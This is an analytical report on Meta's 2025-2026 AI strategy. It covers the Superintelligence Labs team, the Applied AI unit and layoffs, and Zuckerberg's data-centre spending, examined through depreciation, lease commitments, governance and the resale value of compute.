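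The number seems to have grown quickly, or else earlier counts were incomplete. An organisation chart in Mann and Huang's *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, last updated in January 2026, showed more than 60 of the division's leaders and researchers. Nearly 30 of them reported to Wang. The chart covered only the most prominent people, so it does not contradict him, but it does show that other senior people in the division reported to someone else.

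Wang's two figures also describe different groups. Fewer than 200 people, including product staff, built Muse, so some of his 200 or more researchers must have been working on something else.

### The layoffs and the Applied AI unit

In March 2026 Meta created a unit called Applied AI to support MSL's researchers. It had about 6,500 engineers and product managers, according to WIRED's *‘Tell Him He’s a Piece of Shit’* (2026). Much of their work was producing material for training and testing models. One employee described writing puzzles to see how reliably models from Meta and other companies could solve them.

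It makes sense to give such work to engineers. An AI agent can learn from tasks only if somebody can check its answers, and models need harder tasks as they improve. An experienced programmer can set software problems that an ordinary contractor could not. But the work resembles what Scale paid contractors to do, and the engineers had joined Meta to build products. In *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, Stan (2026) described them as elite engineers whom Meta had drafted to label data.

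Many of them had little choice. Employees said Meta told them to join the unit or quit, according to The Free Press Journal. In April the company began tracking activity on workers' laptops under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported that Meta later exposed some of the staff's data, including private conversations and performance information, to other employees.

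Meta then laid off about 8,000 people in May, roughly 10% of its workforce, and dropped plans to fill 6,000 vacancies. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that managers lost their jobs at a higher rate than other staff. Meta wanted simpler reporting lines and more money for AI. In July, 26 employees sued the company, alleging that its use of AI systems and monitoring data singled out people on medical, parental or family leave.

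Meta also moved about 7,000 people to AI work. Tronco reports that they all went to Applied AI, while Reuters' *Zuckerberg says Meta made ‘mistakes’ in AI workforce shift* (2026) mentions only "new initiatives" related to AI. Together, the layoffs and transfers affected about 15,000 people, which fits Sinkewicz's estimate of 20% of employees in *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* (2026).

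In June somebody disrupted an Applied AI presentation with an obscene insult aimed at one of Meta's top AI executives, on a call open to thousands of employees. The Free Press Journal reported that one presenter hid their face. One employee told WIRED that the unit was "literally the gulag". WIRED spoke to only three current employees, all anonymously, and unhappy people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But Stan reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Bosworth, called the reorganisation "atrocious".

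Orosz (2026) made a broader complaint in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, published in a widely read newsletter for software engineers. He wrote that Meta had trusted its engineers for twenty years and given them room to do good work, and that its leaders had wrecked this culture within weeks. He overstates his case by comparing the changes to a blueprint for demolition, but his description of the old culture helps explain the anger. Meta had rewarded engineers for their individual impact, and now it was setting many of them weekly tasks that they considered pointless.

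Wang still has critics inside Meta after Muse's success. In an October 2026 article that Globes published in Hebrew, The Wall Street Journal credited him with bringing Meta back into the AI race but said he had caused resentment among employees.

### What Zuckerberg admitted

Zuckerberg addressed the unrest in a memo to staff, which Reuters reported on 12 June. "We've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more," he wrote. He said Meta would try to find new roles for people it had reassigned to train models. He also promised more money for team events and a hackathon in July, and repeated that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026.

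In the memo, Zuckerberg explained the transfers by saying that creating new roles had let Meta shrink other teams, knowing it could move some people back if it had cut too deeply. Applied AI was therefore partly a reserve of staff, so its size is a poor guide to how many people the researchers needed.

He also promised to reduce the number of people each manager had. Applied AI reportedly had up to 50 employees per manager. Wang presents TBD Lab's ratio, which is four times as high, as one of its strengths, but his researchers had chosen to join, had pod leads to turn to and were working on problems they cared about. Meta had moved many Applied AI employees there against their wishes, and they had a greater need for a manager who could explain the purpose of their work. According to Tronco, four people told Business Insider that in September Meta began asking some Applied AI employees whether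 they would like to manage teams again.

In early July Zuckerberg also admitted to staff that Meta's bets on AI agents "haven't come to fruition yet", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*. Wheatley (2026) reported the same disappointment in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast...*

This remark was partly out of date two months later, when Muse launched. But Meta had also expected AI to help it run with fewer managers and smaller teams. If agents were progressing more slowly than Zuckerberg had hoped, Meta may have cut its staff before it had the tools to replace them.

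### How much did the small team do by itself?

| Group | People | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that built Muse | Fewer than 200 | February to September 2026 | 虎嗅网 |
| Researchers reporting to Wang | More than 200 | October 2026 | TMTPost |
| Applied AI | About 6,500 | June 2026 | WIRED |
| Employees laid off | About 8,000 | May 2026 | Tronco |
| All employees, including most or all of those laid off | 75,472 | End of June 2026 | Tronco |

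Excluding the people it had laid off, Meta had about 67,500 employees at the end of June. Nearly one in ten of them worked in Applied AI, which had more than 30 times as many people as the Muse team.

Wang's figure could still be right, because a group of 200 can decide what to build, design the experiments and train the model while thousands of others supply data, run the chips and maintain the apps. The advice Zuckerberg remembers, that "you don't need a lot of people", is reasonable if it applies to the core research team, but misleading as a description of how many people Meta's whole AI effort needs.

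The dates give Wang's account some support. Meta formed Applied AI in March 2026 and released Muse Spark in early April. Training a frontier model takes many months, so the lab must have done most of the work on its first model before the new unit could contribute much. The lab also had help from people Meta didn't employ, because Meta was buying data from Scale and its many contractors.

Meta released Muse and Muse Wonder about six months after Applied AI started. It has not published how much of their training data came from the unit, so it is unclear whether the unit's engineers wrote the tasks that made Muse reliable or whether Meta took 6,500 people away from useful work for little benefit.

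## What did Meta commit to in late 2025, and why did its finance chief worry?

In the last months of 2025, when the lab was about half a year old, Meta had to decide how much to spend on data centres and chips, which cost it far more than its researchers did.

### Wang's answer and Li's warning

Zuckerberg told Collison that he and his colleagues were "quite excited about the progress" at that point, but Wang was relying only on his gut judgement. According to 凤凰网, Wang called the sum absurdly large and said that whenever it came up, they used to joke about hoping everything would turn out well.

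Li seems to have joked less. Witman quotes Wang as saying that she "pulled me aside many times" in Hawaii. She warned him about the cost of failure, and also told him that the model had to work and that Meta would be fine if it was good. On the podcast, Zuckerberg told Wang that Li had given him quite a scare.

Only Wang has described these conversations, and in his version Li never asks him to spend less. Wang didn't set Meta's budget, so he could have done little about the amount. But he was responsible for the model, and Li wanted him to understand how much money depended on it. This suggests that Zuckerberg had already made up his mind about the spending, or nearly had.

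### What Li told investors

Li sounded much calmer in public. On an earnings call on 29 October 2025, she told investors that the 2026 budget was "not baked yet", but that Meta's need for compute had grown even since the previous quarter (Meta, 2025). She said capex would rise by a "notably larger" amount in 2026 than in 2025. She was also planning for the capacity Meta might need in 2027 and 2028.

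She said Meta wished it already had more compute and could use it profitably in its existing business. She warned investors of large losses from regulation and lawsuits, but did not tell them that a bad model would be a financial disaster. When an analyst asked whether Meta had a target for how much cash to keep, she gave none and said that getting enough compute was the first priority.

Li said in one of her answers that spending would grow in every part of the company in 2026, but that the needs of Meta Superintelligence Labs were growing the most. This helps explain the private warning, because if the lab failed, the biggest part of the increase would lose its main purpose.

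Zuckerberg talked about failure more openly than Li did. He told investors on the same call that Meta might build too much. In the very worst case, he said, it would have built a couple of years too early, and would slow construction, accept "some loss and depreciation" and grow into what it had. Five weeks earlier, a Fortune headline quoted him as saying that "misspending a couple of hundred billion" would be unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side", meaning in building too slowly. So he had publicly accepted the risk of wasting about this much well before Li spoke to Wang in Hawaii.

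In January 2026, a few weeks after the gathering, Meta told investors that it expected higher operating income (profit before interest and tax) in 2026 than in 2025, despite the new spending. Li's warning could still be true, because the forecast covered only one year and most of the cost would reduce Meta's profits later.

### What the cheque was for

Neither man said what the "$100 billion, $200 billion" would be spent on. Most of it was probably Meta's capital budget for 2026. Li was still preparing that budget at the end of October, and in January Meta first forecast it at $115 billion to $135 billion. That forecast is within Zuckerberg's range and is 59% to 87% more than the $72.2 billion Meta spent in 2025.

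Meta was also renting data centres that other companies had yet to finish. By the end of September 2025 it had signed $58.14 billion of leases that had not begun, according to the financial data site OpenCapital. By the end of December the total had risen to $103.77 billion, an increase of about $46 billion in the quarter when Zuckerberg was making his decision. It rose by another $79 billion in the following three months.

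If Zuckerberg's total included those leases, it was too low. The capital budget and six months of new leases come to between $240 billion and $260 billion, though Meta will pay the rent over many years.

Zuckerberg had been careless with large numbers before. At a White House dinner in September 2025, he said Meta would invest "at least $600 billion through 2028" in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that a live microphone then picked him up apologising to President Trump because he hadn't been sure which number Trump wanted. Li later had to clarify the pledge.

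### Why the money had to come first

A lab can train a model in months, but a large data centre usually takes a couple of years to build, and connecting it to enough electricity can take longer. Labs also have to order chips well ahead. Renting doesn't remove the delay. In July 2026 Meta signed about $68 billion of data centre leases that begin in 2027 and 2028, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. Some of Meta's leases will not begin until 2036.

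When The Information interviewed Zuckerberg in July 2025, Meta was trying to shorten the wait by putting servers in tents. But a tent only replaces the building, and the servers still need chips and power.

If Meta had waited about four months for Muse Spark, it still would not have known whether the new team could build a frontier-class model. The first of the lab's models that Meta called frontier-class was Muse Wonder, released in October 2026. Waiting for it would have delayed the decision by about ten months, and much of the capacity Meta wanted in 2027 would have arrived in 2028.

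Other companies would also have been ahead of Meta in the queue. Morgan Stanley found that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon had promised $1.1 trillion for data centre leases that had not begun, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Those five and the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom had also agreed to buy $1.7 trillion of chips, memory, networking equipment and other supplies.

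The lab could probably have built its first model, Muse Spark, without this money, since few of the chips Meta ordered at the end of 2025 could have arrived in time to train it. Meta needed the new capacity to train later models and to serve users if its products became popular. This made the gamble larger, because Meta was preparing for the success of products that depended on models nobody had seen.

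Zuckerberg could argue for going ahead without knowing that the models would be good. He told investors that some people expected superintelligence within a few years, while others thought it would take five, seven or more. Building early would leave Meta ready if superintelligence came soon, and if it came late, Meta could use the extra compute to choose better posts and advertisements. It might also sell spare capacity to other companies. He described the existing business as "compute-starved" and said that Meta kept building what seemed like an aggressive amount and then finding profitable uses for more.

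This is a reasonable argument for building more than Meta strictly needed, and Li agreed with part of it on the call. It is a weaker argument for spending any particular sum. The advertising system could profitably use more compute in 2025, but it may not have been able to use another $100 billion worth, and each further improvement in advertising is likely to earn less than the one before.

Building too early also costs more for some assets than others. After two idle years, land and a grid connection will still be useful, but chips that Meta expects to last 5.5 years will have lost 36% of their assumed life. Li's partial answer was to prepare sites in stages so that Meta could add capacity quickly when needed. Meta could then pay early for the things that take longest and buy at least some of the chips later.

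### How $100 billion reaches the accounts

In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's business generated about $30 billion in cash before capital expenditures (capex). Meta spent $19.4 billion on capex, which left $10.6 billion of free cash flow. At that rate, the business would generate about $120 billion in a year. Meta's first capex forecast for 2026 was $115 billion to $135 billion, which would use nearly all of that cash or exceed it.

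So unless the business grew, Meta would have to spend roughly all the cash it generated on data centres and chips, and use savings or borrowing for dividends, share buybacks and any legal penalties. At the end of September 2025 it had $44.4 billion in cash and securities and $28.8 billion of debt. Revenue was rising by 26% a year, so Li could expect growth, but she had little room for a mistake.

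Profit falls more slowly. If Meta spends all the money on equipment and spreads the cost over 5.5 years, the life it assumes for most of its servers, $100 billion of spending leads to about $18 billion of depreciation a year, and $200 billion leads to about $36 billion.

In 2025 Meta had revenue of $201.0 billion and costs of $117.7 billion, leaving operating income of $83.3 billion. The table compares the two possible cheques with that year's results.

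| | $100 billion | $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of 2025 capex ($72.2 billion) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Depreciation per year | $18.2 billion | $36.4 billion |
| Depreciation as a share of 2025 operating income | 22% | 44% |

Even the larger sum would not have bankrupted Meta. If the equipment had earned nothing, Meta would still have made about $47 billion a year at its 2025 level of business. But it would have lost nearly half its operating income for more than five years, which most finance chiefs would consider very bad.

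The example overstates the yearly charge because some of the money pays for buildings. If, to invent a split, $60 billion of the first $100 billion went on chips and $40 billion on buildings that last 25 years, depreciation would be $12.5 billion a year instead of $18.2 billion. But the example also leaves out electricity, staff and repairs. Meta could save some of those costs by switching machines off, but it would still have to record the depreciation.

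The bigger danger is that Meta has to keep spending. If it bought $100 billion of equipment every year, depreciation on that equipment would be about $18 billion in the first year, $36 billion in the second and $55 billion in the third, because each year's purchases add to the charge for earlier ones. By the fifth year it would be $91 billion, more than Meta's operating income in 2025. Revenue would have to grow a great deal just to keep profit steady.

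Li could forecast higher profits for 2026 and still be frightened of a bad model because that year's accounts would show only part of the cost of Meta's commitments. Equipment that Meta installs in the middle of a year adds only half a year's depreciation to that year's costs, and a data centre still under construction adds none.

### Where the money came from

Meta's money came mainly from advertising, which brought in $50.1 billion of its $51.2 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2025. But the company had already begun to use other people's money too.

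In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl to build Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana. The venture borrowed $27 billion from PIMCO, BlackRock, Apollo and other investors, and Blue Owl put in $3 billion, according to Bloomingbit's *Another AI bubble theory*. A few weeks later Meta raised another $30 billion by selling bonds, more than all the debt it had reported at the end of September.

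Li explained on the October call how Meta would account for the Louisiana site. Meta owns 20% of the venture and pays 20% of the remaining construction costs. It doesn't count the construction as capex, and it records its own payments as "other investing cash flows", which don't reduce free cash flow. Capex and free cash flow therefore understate how much Meta is building.

Meta will be the only tenant, yet it does not record the venture's $27 billion of debt as its own. US accounting rules generally require a company to include such a venture in its accounts if it controls the activities that matter most to the venture's results. Meta argues that it does not have to, because it would not be responsible for finding new tenants if it left, according to The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt*. The Next Web compares such methods in its headline to the trick that brought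 down the energy company Enron in 2001. The comparison is unfair to Meta, since Enron deceived investors about its debts, while Li discussed the Louisiana arrangement with analysts within days. But lenders clearly lent the money because they expected Meta to pay the rent.

Li described the venture as a way to share costs while nobody knew how much capacity Meta would need, which is consistent with a worry about building too much. The venture also let Meta start a very large project without immediately adding $27 billion to its reported debt.

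Meta kept borrowing after the decision. In the second quarter of 2026 it issued $24.9 billion of long-term debt and bought back no shares, according to Fortune (2026). Meta (2026) reported $83.66 billion of long-term debt at the end of June, nearly three times its total debt nine months earlier.

### Commitments outside the balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a particular day. If Meta signs a 15-year lease on a data centre that will open in 2028, it does not owe rent yet, so it leaves the lease off the balance sheet until it can use the site. Accountants treat an order for chips in much the same way until the supplier delivers them. Companies describe these off-balance-sheet commitments in the notes to their accounts. Axios compares them to a family's agreement to rent a holiday house for the next five summers. A bank assessing the family for a loan would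 not treat that agreement like a mortgage, but the family still has to pay the rent.

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei added up these commitments at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. It counted long-term contracts for chips and servers that suppliers had not delivered, as well as leases on data centres that were not yet operating. Yamada (2026), in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*, reported that Meta's share was about $420 billion. Nikkei used the companies' latest financial statements and other materials, and some of its figures were estimates.

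Nikkei's total for Meta can be reproduced from the company's accounts. In *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts, Meta listed $182.88 billion of leases that had not begun and $237.67 billion of contracts that it could not cancel, for a total of $420.55 billion. Dina mentions the Louisiana venture's $27 billion as part of Nikkei's total, but the leases and contracts already add up to that total, so Nikkei probably did not add the venture's debt separately. Meta's future rent for the site may be among the leases.

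This also means Dina's claim that Meta has disclosed no comparable total is true only in a narrow sense, since Meta publishes both parts of the sum every quarter. Later figures, taken from the filing Meta made nine days after Dina's article, appear in 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026) and Rijo's *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026).

| End of | Leases not begun | Contracts Meta can't cancel | Total | Source |
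|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $182.9 billion | $237.7 billion | $420.6 billion | Meta |
| June 2026 | $279.0 billion | $349.3 billion | $628.3 billion | Arkolith |
| September 2026 | $355.7 billion | $454.5 billion | $810.2 billion | 金融界 |

金融界 puts the September total at about $825 billion because it counts up to $14.7 billion of cloud computing that Meta must buy only if the supplier can't sell it to someone else.

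Investors still cannot identify Zuckerberg's cheque in these figures, because Meta does not report which contracts resulted from which decision. But they can see that Meta kept adding commitments before seeing results for most of 2026. The total nearly doubled between March and September, before the lab had released a model that Meta considered frontier-class, and Meta signed the July leases in the same month that Zuckerberg admitted his disappointment to staff.

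Nikkei's term "hidden debt" is somewhat misleading. BTW Media points out that Meta did not borrow the money or hand it over when it signed the leases. The totals also count rent due decades from now at full value, although a payment in 2050 is less of a burden than one next year. And Meta will get something in return, such as chips or the use of a building. Gonzales of the credit rating agency Moody's more accurately told Fortune (2026) that such leases were "yet to be on the balance sheet".

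Adding the whole $420 billion to Meta's capex forecasts would count some purchases twice, because much of that sum will become capex when suppliers deliver the servers.

The commitments matter mainly because they make it harder for Meta to stop. In October 2025, Zuckerberg said that in the worst case Meta would slow construction and grow into what it had built. Meta can do that with projects it hasn't started, but it can't simply cancel orders it has already placed. In its accounts for March 2026, Meta expected to pay $47.65 billion in 2027 under its purchase contracts. By September, the amount due in 2027 was $121.4 billion, according to 金融界. One supplier's contract restricts how Meta can use $5 billion of its cash until it has met its obligation to buy.

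### Who could have refused?

Zuckerberg controls Meta through its Class B shares, nearly all of which he owns. Each carries ten votes, while an ordinary Class A share carries one. In January 2025 Meta had about 2.19 billion Class A shares and 344 million Class B shares, according to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025). Class B therefore made up less than 14% of the shares but carried about 61% of the votes.

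Even if every other shareholder had opposed the spending, they couldn't have outvoted Zuckerberg. They could sell their shares, and Witman writes that investors have "flinched" each time Meta raised its spending plans. A lower share price makes it more expensive to pay staff in shares, so Zuckerberg can't ignore it entirely, but it doesn't force him to change his mind.

Meta's board of directors has more formal power. Directors can reject a budget or dismiss a chief executive, and they have a legal duty to act in the interests of the company and all its shareholders. But Zuckerberg also chairs the board, and his votes decide who gets elected to it. Directors who blocked his most important project could expect to lose their seats. Meta has not published what the directors said about the commitment, so they may have questioned him closely and made him change parts of it.

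Shareholders can sue directors, but usually only after the harm has happened. In July 2021 a group of them sued some of Meta's directors and officers over how the company had handled users' data. The trial began four years later, and the two sides agreed to settle the next day. A lawsuit over AI spending would probably be harder to win, because American courts rarely overrule a business decision that directors made honestly and with reasonable care, even if it loses a lot of money.

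Lenders could also have refused, but they had little reason to, because Meta could repay them from advertising revenue even if its models were poor. According to Fortune (2026), Moody's expected large tech companies to owe heavy rents in the future but saw no imminent threat to their credit ratings. Lenders who are confident of repayment do little to stop a project that is bad for shareholders.

In October 2026 Meta was planning a new class of non-voting shares. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reported that the shares would raise cash while protecting Zuckerberg's control. The plan came after Meta's free cash flow turned negative for a quarter, according to 东方财富网's *Meta未来支出承诺增至8250亿美元 AI算力军备竞赛再加码* (2026).

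Zuckerberg was not close to losing his majority of the votes. Based on the January 2025 share count, Meta would have had to issue about 1.25 billion new Class A shares, more than half the number that already existed, to reduce the Class B shares to 50% of the votes. He also loses votes when he sells or gives away his own shares, but Meta could issue non-voting stock to raise money without reducing his share of the vote.

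Li had less power than any of them to stop the plan, because a finance chief works for the chief executive. She can argue against a budget, ask for a smaller one, or take her concerns to the directors who oversee the accounts. She must also certify that the financial statements are accurate, and she can resign if she thinks investors are being misled. But she cannot veto a legal investment that the chief executive wants and the board accepts.

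The finance chief seems to have influenced how Meta made the commitment. On the October call she stressed "maximum long-term flexibility", and she described the staged sites and the Louisiana venture as ways to get it. The forecast that operating income would rise in 2026 also gave investors a standard for judging the spending. Better financing could reduce Meta's losses if a model failed, but it couldn't improve the model itself, so she kept taking Wang aside.

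## How much could Meta recover if its models failed?

Zuckerberg's answer to Li's warning, given on the podcast, was that if AI succeeds and only Meta's models disappoint, "plenty of other people want all our compute". He added that an H100 chip was worth more than it had been a year earlier, and that owning data centres is cheaper than renting them.

He had used this argument before. In May 2026 he said that companies asked Meta "almost every week" to sell them access to models, or compute for more than Meta had paid, according to TechRadar. Your AI Reference (2026) quotes him saying the option to sell was "partially what gives us confidence" to build so much. In October 2025 he had also mentioned to investors that Meta could sell spare capacity, so resale was probably part of his reasoning when he made the commitment.

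### Has Meta sold any compute?

In May Meta was selling no computing capacity, because its own teams kept using whatever it built. On 1 July Bloomberg reported that Meta was setting up a business to sell its excess capacity. Meta's shares rose by nearly 9% that day, according to Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business* (2026), so investors evidently liked Meta having a fallback.

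Meta was considering two services, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute*. It could charge developers to use AI models on its servers, including its own Muse Spark, or rent out the chips. If Meta's models failed, few people would pay to use them, so Meta would have to rent out chips or run other companies' models.

Zuckerberg confirmed the following week that Meta was exploring the idea. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg confirms Meta is eyeing an AI cloud business* pointed out that cloud computing has lower profit margins than Meta is used to, and that Meta has never run such a business. Serving thousands of small customers would be harder than renting a whole building to one large lab, which Meta soon seemed to be trying. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* that Meta was in early talks in mid-July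 to lease compute to Anthropic. The deal could be worth up to $10 billion over two years, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Meta in talks to lease AI computing power to Anthropic*.

Even if the companies signed it, Meta would receive at most about $5 billion a year, less than 4% of the low end of its 2026 capex forecast. The talks support Zuckerberg's claim that other companies want Meta's compute, but they don't show that anyone would take all of it.

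### What is an H100 worth?

Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, and labs used it to train many of the leading models of the next two years. Its rental price fell in 2025 as newer chips arrived, and many people expected it to keep falling, but then demand jumped. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives the example of Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter.

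The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Akash Network (2026), a marketplace for computing power. List prices are much higher. On 10 October 2026, two days before the podcast came out, Amazon charged $5.97 an hour for H100s that customers booked and paid for in advance, and $6.88 on demand, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* (2026). A lab that rents thousands of chips for a year would expect a large discount, so the contract price is a better guide to what Meta could charge.

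Rents had clearly risen, but the comparison with "a year ago" makes the increase look larger because October 2025 was the low point of the market. A higher rent also doesn't necessarily make the chip worth more, because the chip is a year older. Suppose an H100 had four useful years left in October 2025. At $1.70 an hour, it would earn about $59,600 over those years if it never stood idle. A year later it has three years left, and at $2.35 an hour it would earn about $61,800. That is a gain of 4% before electricity and other costs. If rents had risen by less than a third, the chip would have lost value.

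So Zuckerberg was probably right about the H100, but the gain depends on rents staying high for another three years. Akash Network argues that rents rose because capacity had sold out, "not because the hardware got more valuable". An owner earns the same either way, but a shortage ends when supply catches up, and Meta is one of the companies adding capacity fastest.

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks prices over a longer period. For chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, the median on-demand rent rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For older chips, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These medians are rough because the chips on offer change from month to month and each group mixes expensive models with cheap ones. Still, they suggest that the boom has not stopped rents for the oldest chips from falling, and that rents for today's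 chips will probably fall too as they age.

### How long do chips last?

At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, a change it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by nearly $3 billion. In 2025 Microsoft and Alphabet used about six years for their servers, while Amazon cut the life of some of its equipment from six years to five because AI was developing so fast.

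Critics think these lives are too long. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused large technology companies of inflating their profits this way. He thought two to three years was more realistic. If $100 billion of chips lasted three years, Meta would subtract about $33 billion a year from profit instead of $18 billion.

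Chips may also lose value unevenly. Companies usually subtract the same amount from equipment's book value every year, but DSHR's Blog (2025) argues that this overstates the value of older equipment that still works. After two years, Meta's accounts would value a server at 64% of its original price, but if its market value fell by 35% a year, it would be worth only 42%. Lenders who accept chips as security for loans face the same problem. The blog warns that lenders who assume a five-year life will run into trouble, and repeats a rumour that one was assuming seven years.

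The blog's evidence comes from bitcoin mining, where the graphics chips that miners first used stopped being productive after about five quarters. Later chips, designed for mining, lasted about four years. But miners compete for a limited number of new bitcoins, so each faster machine reduces what the older ones earn. Demand for AI can grow along with the supply of chips. In early 2026 it grew faster than the supply, so the rent for a chip released in 2022 could still rise.

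An old chip is also cheap to run. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 14 cents an hour if electricity is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it rents for $2.35 an hour, the owner earns far more than the electricity costs by keeping it on. Owners usually replace such chips because newer ones would do more with the same building and electricity supply. A useful life of 5.5 years seems a reasonable guess while compute is scarce, but it could be much too long in a glut.

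### Is it cheaper to own?

A company that rents out data centres has to make a profit, so Meta should save money by building its own. Ordinary suppliers that rent out AI chips have gross margins of around 30%, according to *Meta Compute*, an analysis of Meta's plans to sell capacity (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026), so about 70 cents of each dollar a customer pays covers the direct cost of providing the compute. If Meta could provide it as cheaply as its suppliers do, it could keep some of the other 30 cents.

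Yet Meta also rents a lot of computing capacity. Meta (2025) told investors that it would meet its needs by building its own infrastructure and "contracting with third party cloud providers". Its first outlook for 2026 listed spending on those providers among the main reasons its costs would rise. Many of them are neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialise in renting out AI chips. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Meta would pay it up to $14.2 billion for capacity through 2031. By the summer of 2026 Meta had promised neoclouds about $48 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

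Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Meta contracted for more than five gigawatts of data center capacity in the first half of 2026. Some of this was cloud capacity, which comes with chips, and some was colocation, where Meta rents space and power and installs its own chips. For comparison, Cheeky Pint described Meta's whole AI infrastructure in October as passing five gigawatts. Most of the capacity Meta is now adding comes from other companies.

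Meta pays these suppliers mainly because they can provide capacity sooner. That may be a good reason, but it weakens Zuckerberg's point, since owning is cheaper only for the data centres Meta owns. Renting would normally also protect Meta from being stuck with equipment it doesn't need, but it gets little of that protection because it has signed many long contracts that it can't cancel. If Meta sublets a rented building for less than its own rent, it will lose the difference.

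### What does $15 billion a gigawatt cover?

Zuckerberg's figure of "15 billion a gigawatt" is too low to be the price of a data centre. *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, from the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, which is highly critical of the industry, estimates that equipping 61 gigawatts of computing would take more than $1 trillion of Nvidia hardware. That is over $16 billion a gigawatt, excluding buildings.

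The figure makes more sense as a yearly running cost, which is how Wallace reports it, but electricity accounts for little of it. Even at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of continuous power costs less than $900 million a year, and staff and repairs are unlikely to cost $14 billion.

The $15 billion probably includes a yearly share of the construction cost. Spreading $55 billion, the middle of Zuckerberg's range for building a gigawatt, over 5.5 years gives $10 billion a year. Interest at 5% would add at most $2.75 billion a year, and electricity would bring the total to nearly $14 billion, leaving about $1 billion for everything else. If that is what Zuckerberg meant, Meta has to earn roughly $15 billion a year from each gigawatt to get its money back. Adding that figure to the construction cost would then count the chips twice.

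### If only Meta's models disappoint

Reselling compute looks very attractive at the highest recent prices. SpaceX, which owns large AI data centres, has rented compute to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that deals like this bring in about $50 billion a year per gigawatt, more than three times Zuckerberg's figure of $15 billion. They predict that Meta will sign a few such deals.

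They also report that SpaceX's two big customers, Anthropic and Google, pay three to four times as much as other suppliers charge. This implies an ordinary price of about $12 billion to $17 billion a year per gigawatt, at which Meta would recover between 80% and slightly more than 100% of its costs. If Meta rented out a large part of its fleet, it would probably have to accept ordinary prices or less. Five gigawatts at SpaceX's rate would cost customers $250 billion a year, which is more than Meta's revenue in 2025.

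Meta would probably find buyers for its computing capacity. If its models failed while AI kept growing, people would use its competitors' models, and those competitors would need more chips. Meta could also use some of the capacity itself. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think Meta wants to make its advertising recommendation systems more than ten times as complex, and they credit earlier spending on chips with much of the recent growth in its revenue.

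But very few companies could rent compute by the gigawatt, and most of them are Meta's rivals. Google and Amazon also sell compute. Meta would be helping a competitor beat it, and the competitor could bargain hard if it knew that Meta had no other use for the chips. Zuckerberg also wants to own his technology from the chips up, and a lab whose software runs on Nvidia's chips would probably pay less for chips that Meta designed for its own use.

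The SpaceX contracts have another weakness as a model for Meta. They run for three years, but either side can cancel within 90 days. Similar terms would let Meta take its chips back if its researchers needed them, but the customer could also leave if demand fell, while Meta still owed years of rent on some of its data centres.

This market was also much less promising when Li gave her warning. At the end of 2025, H100 rents had only just started to recover from their low, and nobody had signed a contract as large and short as SpaceX's. Zuckerberg could reasonably have hoped to find customers, but the prices that now make resale look profitable came later.

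### If demand falls everywhere

Zuckerberg's answer assumes that AI succeeds in general. If demand for AI falls everywhere, the labs that might have rented Meta's chips will have spare chips of their own.

The two kinds of failure would cost Meta very different amounts. The recovery rates below are illustrative. "Recovered" means the value Meta gets by selling the equipment, renting it out or using it for something else.

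| | Only Meta's models fail | Demand for AI falls everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Share recovered | 80% | 30% |
| Loss on $100 billion | $20 billion | $70 billion |
| Loss on $200 billion | $40 billion | $140 billion |
| Loss on $100 billion, compared with operating income in 2025 | 24% | 84% |

The expected loss depends on how likely each kind of failure is. If three in four failures affected only Meta, the expected loss on $100 billion would be $32.5 billion. If half affected the whole industry, it would be $45 billion. Li's warning sounds exaggerated for a loss of $20 billion, which a company with Meta's profits could absorb, but it fits a loss of $70 billion or $140 billion much better.

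Low running costs would make a general slump worse. An H100 uses 14 cents of electricity an hour, so its rent could fall by more than 90% before its owner would save money by switching it off. Most owners would keep their chips running and accept whatever price they could get, so the glut would take a long time to clear.

Economists call this wrong-way risk, which means that a protection gets weaker just when it is needed. For example, if a farmer buys flood insurance from a company that insures only farms in the same valley, a flood that ruins the farm may also bankrupt the insurer. Resale would protect Meta reasonably well against its own mistakes, but poorly against a collapse in demand for AI.

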